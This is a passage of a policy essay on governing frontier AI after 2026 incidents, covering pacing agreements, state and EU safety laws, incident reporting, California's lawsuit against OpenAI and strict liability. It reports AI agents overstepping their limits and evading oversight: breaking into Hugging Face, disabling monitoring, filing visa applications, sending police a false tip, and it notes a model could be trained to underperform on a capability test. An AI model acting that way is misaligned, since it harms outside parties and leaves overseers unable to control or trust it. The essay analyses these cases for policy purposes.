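Any company can, however, legally pause on its own. Anthropic didn't need an exemption to postpone its model, nor did OpenAI for its pauses. It is also unsettled whether a joint slowdown would be illegal. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether such an agreement needs special protection or whether existing law is already enough to distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an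 exemption a ruse.

### Chinese rivals and investors

Even a legal agreement between American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so a one-year slowdown could erase that lead. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and therefore wants the United States to seek an agreement with China.

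A slowdown in the United States would probably slow China too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced technology to steal, so a one-year American delay would shrink the American lead by less than a year. The less Chinese developers rely on American models, the closer that reduction would be to a full year.

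Investors may not be a major obstacle to slowing down. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial public offering price of $83 before the company's November announcement. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading afterward. One morning's trading is weak evidence, however. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or liked the idea of a law that would also slow Anthropic's rivals. They might react differently to an open-ended pause.

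### Who gains from a slowdown?

That second possibility underlies the charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics suspect the leading companies want rules partly to hold back smaller rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

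The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic. A rule that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. But a fixed limit on capability would let weaker companies catch up, so the leader would lose most from it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit of this kind. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain that developers would agree not to pass a certain score for predicting text until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. All three support the idea but warn that a company could deliberately train a very capable model to score badly.

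## Government rules made before and after the 2026 incidents

When the public heard about the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, lawmakers had written most of the AI safety laws that existed that December. Since then, governments have made demands and recommendations and filed a lawsuit, but the new bills are still proposals.

| Measure | Proposed | Outcome | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Adopted in 2024 | August 2025 for general-purpose models, with enforcement from August 2026 |
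| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Never |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed in September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed in December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Before July 2026 | Signed in July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| **The public learns of the break-in** | | **July 2026** | |
| Federal AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Not passed | |
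| White House demand for incident reports | October 2026 | Announced without a new law | Immediately |
| California's plan for mandatory standards | November 2026 | Recommendation only | |
| British "Manchester Compact" | November 2026 | Proposal only | |

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act more than a year before ChatGPT came out, intending to regulate AI mainly by how it was used. France later proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. But by late 2023 France had reversed its position and, with Germany and Italy, argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves so that European companies could compete in a "global race". In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) connects the reversal to the French AI company Mistral. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French secretary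 of state for digital affairs, warned that the Act could kill the company if compliance cost too much.

The three governments lost most of that argument. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft. Developers must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

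In August 2026 the EU gained the power to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). This was within two weeks of OpenAI admitting its part in the break-in, but the admission did not lead to the change, because the EU had set the date in 2024.

Concern about competition has delayed other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It wanted to lighten the burden on European companies, and the technical standards weren't ready. Earlier that year it had withdrawn a planned directive on AI liability.

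### California's veto and second attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to assess the risk of catastrophe, be able to shut a model down completely, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this clearly raised the risk of severe harm.

Supporters wanted the state to act before a disaster. Opponents argued that compliance costs would hurt start-ups and leave the market to the largest companies, and that developers would stop sharing free models for fear of being sued. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing a state bill.

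*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, describes how political pressure narrowed the bill. The narrowed bill covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. An early version also covered cheaper models with equal performance, but legislators removed that clause. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

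The cost condition would have quickly become outdated. The note cites a forecast that training a model of that size would cost about $155 million in 2024 but $31 million by 2029. As costs fell, the law would have covered fewer and fewer models, even among those as capable as the ones it was written for.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the group's "trust, but verify" approach, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report what it calls a critical safety incident.

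SB 53 passed without a major AI accident to prompt it. It passed because of an expert report and an earlier failed bill that had made the subject familiar. Industry pressure had more influence on its content. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied them, giving up safety and liability provisions.

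Fear of losing to China is a poor argument against incident reporting in particular. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only two jurisdictions that required it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A US requirement would have given American developers a duty that their Chinese rivals already had.

### New York and Illinois

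New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

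New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026). A first fine is capped at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the act covers.

Illinois went further by requiring large developers to have independent audits every year. Its SB 315 is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in the month the break-in became public, but the text was already finished by then. The audits begin in 2028, so they cannot yet have changed how any company tests its agents.

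States passed these laws while national politics was moving against regulation. In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them, and Vice President JD Vance warned that restrictions could paralyse a promising technology. Kraus attributes much of this shift to lobbying by AI companies and to competition with China, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. Fear of falling behind seems to have kept Congress from legislating, and it helped weaken the state laws.

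### Why the break-in fell outside the reporting laws

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition to the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. Even losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed.

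The fourth category has no such requirement, but an incident must meet three conditions:

- The model deceived its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- It showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The break-in arguably met the second condition, since OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and did not intend them to attack a real company. Whether it met the first depends on whether the agents hid what they were doing or simply used every available means. Arnold and Llerena think the third is the hardest to meet, because the damage was small and far from mass casualties. A company may also need to investigate before it knows whether a model deceived it, but a report is meant to start that investigation.

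The state would not have learned much from a report, either, because the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. LaRoche (2026) adds in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

Europe's law worked somewhat better. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required it to, but may not require developers to report some future incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025) covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. An agent could enter a company's servers, look around and leave without causing any of these. GovAI also points out that the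 EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn.

### Proposals since the break-in

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover models in training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

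OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not the visa applications filed by Anthropic's model, because that model used a public form and bypassed no security. The request shows how a failure can lead a company to support a law it had opposed, and how a company can ask for a rule that fits an incident it has already had.

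Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, which would require AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Representative Ted Lieu, one of its supporters, said in August that Congress had to pass it that year because AI models were already hacking companies. Also in August, a group of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

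On 18 November California recommended that the state set mandatory safety standards, which SB 53 had avoided. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* compares the recommendations with emergency-shutdown proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 23 November. It objects that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence without establishing what evidence would justify it, who would decide, or whether the procedure works. OpenAI's own kill switch failed in September, which supports the last objection.

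Four months is too short to conclude that these proposals have failed. Congress took two years to create the Federal Aviation Agency after the Grand Canyon collision, even though the plan was already under way when it happened.

### The White House demand

President Trump's administration had preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, before the break-in, an executive order set up voluntary government testing of models before release. On 29 September the White House announced another order and an agreement with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. The September order also told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to *Government Renames AI, Launches Task Force* (Dirty Static, 2026).

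Days later, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to deal with AI's security risks while keeping the United States competitive. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the plans did not mention the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency.

The task force's tone changed on 9 October, after Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. In a statement to all AI companies, the task force said they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, a process it called "not optional."

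Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reprint the full statement. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with leading AI companies but cites no statute and specifies no consequence for a company that fails to report. The memorandum is not legally binding, and companies that never signed it have made no commitment under it. On this evidence, the reporting demand has little legal force, although the administration called it mandatory.

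The government can put pressure on companies without a statute. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that the earlier voluntary arrangements strongly implied that companies might face restrictions on releasing their products if they refused. Kahn calls the October demand the closest the administration had come to a mandate, and Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes it as a rare effort to exert more power over AI companies.

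Anthropic's disclosure almost certainly prompted the demand, since the task force issued it within a day or so of hearing from Anthropic and gave the disclosure as a reason. Yet the visa applications did almost no harm, while the far more serious Hugging Face break-in had brought no such order in the eleven weeks after OpenAI admitted it. One likely reason is that the visa forms involved the government's own systems. Another is that the task force did not exist in July.

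Immediate disclosure is also difficult because a company can't report an incident it hasn't detected. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Requiring companies to report quickly therefore does little good unless they must also monitor their models.

### From threats to limited liability

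At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents. The next day three federal agencies, including the cybersecurity agency that had been missing, published voluntary advice on handling incidents during agent training and testing.

In mid-November the task force took a gentler approach, urging federal agencies to limit regulatory liability over the next 12 months for companies that voluntarily disclosed critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials feared that the existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. Emergent sells AI software, and its account relies on an unnamed official, so the details are uncertain.

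GovAI had recommended trying such a safe harbour in September, for good reason. Hoefer explains that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a regulator or someone suing the company. A critic could still say the rules were weakened, since the safe harbour replaced a threat within five weeks.

Aviation rules also protect people who report their mistakes, but a pilot who stays silent risks a fine or a suspended licence. An AI company faces no stated federal penalty for hiding an incident, so protection from penalties gives it less reason to report one. The task force's advice also can't stop a state or a private victim from suing.

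### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, days after that advice, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He had announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company on the 30th.

California sued OpenAI under laws that long predate AI agents, so it did not need SB 53 to bring the case. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its tests poorly and misleading the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed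 only 27 cases.

The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July.

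California is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, a very small amount for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, and it is asking for a court order to change them, which could affect OpenAI's tests more than the fines would.

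In the complaint, Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its admission in October that agents had disabled monitoring. A rival might conclude that it is safer to publish less. But Bonta also attacks OpenAI for the incidents it did not publish, so withholding information would also be legally risky.

### Strict liability

In most claims for accidental harm, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes a person or company responsible for harm even if they were careful. Kahn gives the example of a pet tiger, whose owner in many places must pay for any injury it causes, however strong the cage was.

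Suppose an agent wipes a clinic's records and the clinic loses $2 million. Under negligence, the clinic would have to show what the developer should have done differently, and the evidence might be in the developer's logs. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the agent caused the loss. Strict liability would suit AI agents well, because even a developer often can't explain why a model misbehaved. It would also protect people who never bought the agent.

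Strict liability could also change a race between companies. In Tan's model, a company held back only when it alone had to pay for the disaster it caused. A strict liability law that applied to every developer would give each of them that reason to hold back.

Kahn writes that strict liability might not work, might discourage open-source AI, and might lead AI companies to compete with their own customers. A company can't pay more than its assets, so the threat of damages above that amount gives it no further reason to be careful. Someone who gives a model away has no income from it to cover claims and can't recall the copies. A developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes with its model may prefer to take over the customer's business and control how the model is used.

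Another limit of liability is that it depends on harm, and the visa applications in the 2026 incidents caused hardly any. A company that nearly caused a disaster would owe little or nothing, even though the near miss might be the best warning anyone gets. Reporting duties could cover such cases.

The idea of strict liability predates the break-ins. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a lawsuit from 1 June that included a strict liability claim. The lawsuit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, including children, not agents escaping from tests. In its complaint, Florida's Department of Legal Affairs blames the harm on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", so at least one state has made competitive pressure part of its legal case.

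The EU has adopted a limited form of strict liability. A revised directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer pay for damage caused by a defect, without the claimant having to prove fault. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

### Britain's call for an agreement

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI.

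Burnham's main warning was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The call came four months after the break-in, but AI company employees had worried about this danger regardless of any accident. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and though neither has agreed to anything yet, an agreement there could ease the fear that one country's caution would help the other.

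Britain still has no AI safety law. A parliamentary committee called for one in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British rules may therefore have to wait for international agreement, which is the slowest part of the process.

### Which rules are about agents?

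The EU and state laws regulate the companies that develop the largest models. They apply to agents only because agents run on those models, and they contain little about permissions, identity or logs.

The federal advice of October deals with agents directly. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not an outsider is harmed. The visa applications seem to fit this definition, as does the Hugging Face break-in, which the state laws arguably missed. The advice treats cases where an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving as a different problem.

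It also defines a near miss and recommends that companies keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. It recommends that they reconstruct what the agent did, find the cause and strengthen their controls before they restart the system. Aviation adopted similar measures over several decades. Three agencies published these recommendations within three months of OpenAI's admission, but no company has to follow them.

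The Kill Switch Act would require one control on AI agents, a way to stop them. It is aimed at AI companies, which can shut down models running on their own computers. It would be of little use against an OpenClaw agent like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh, because people run OpenClaw on machines they control.
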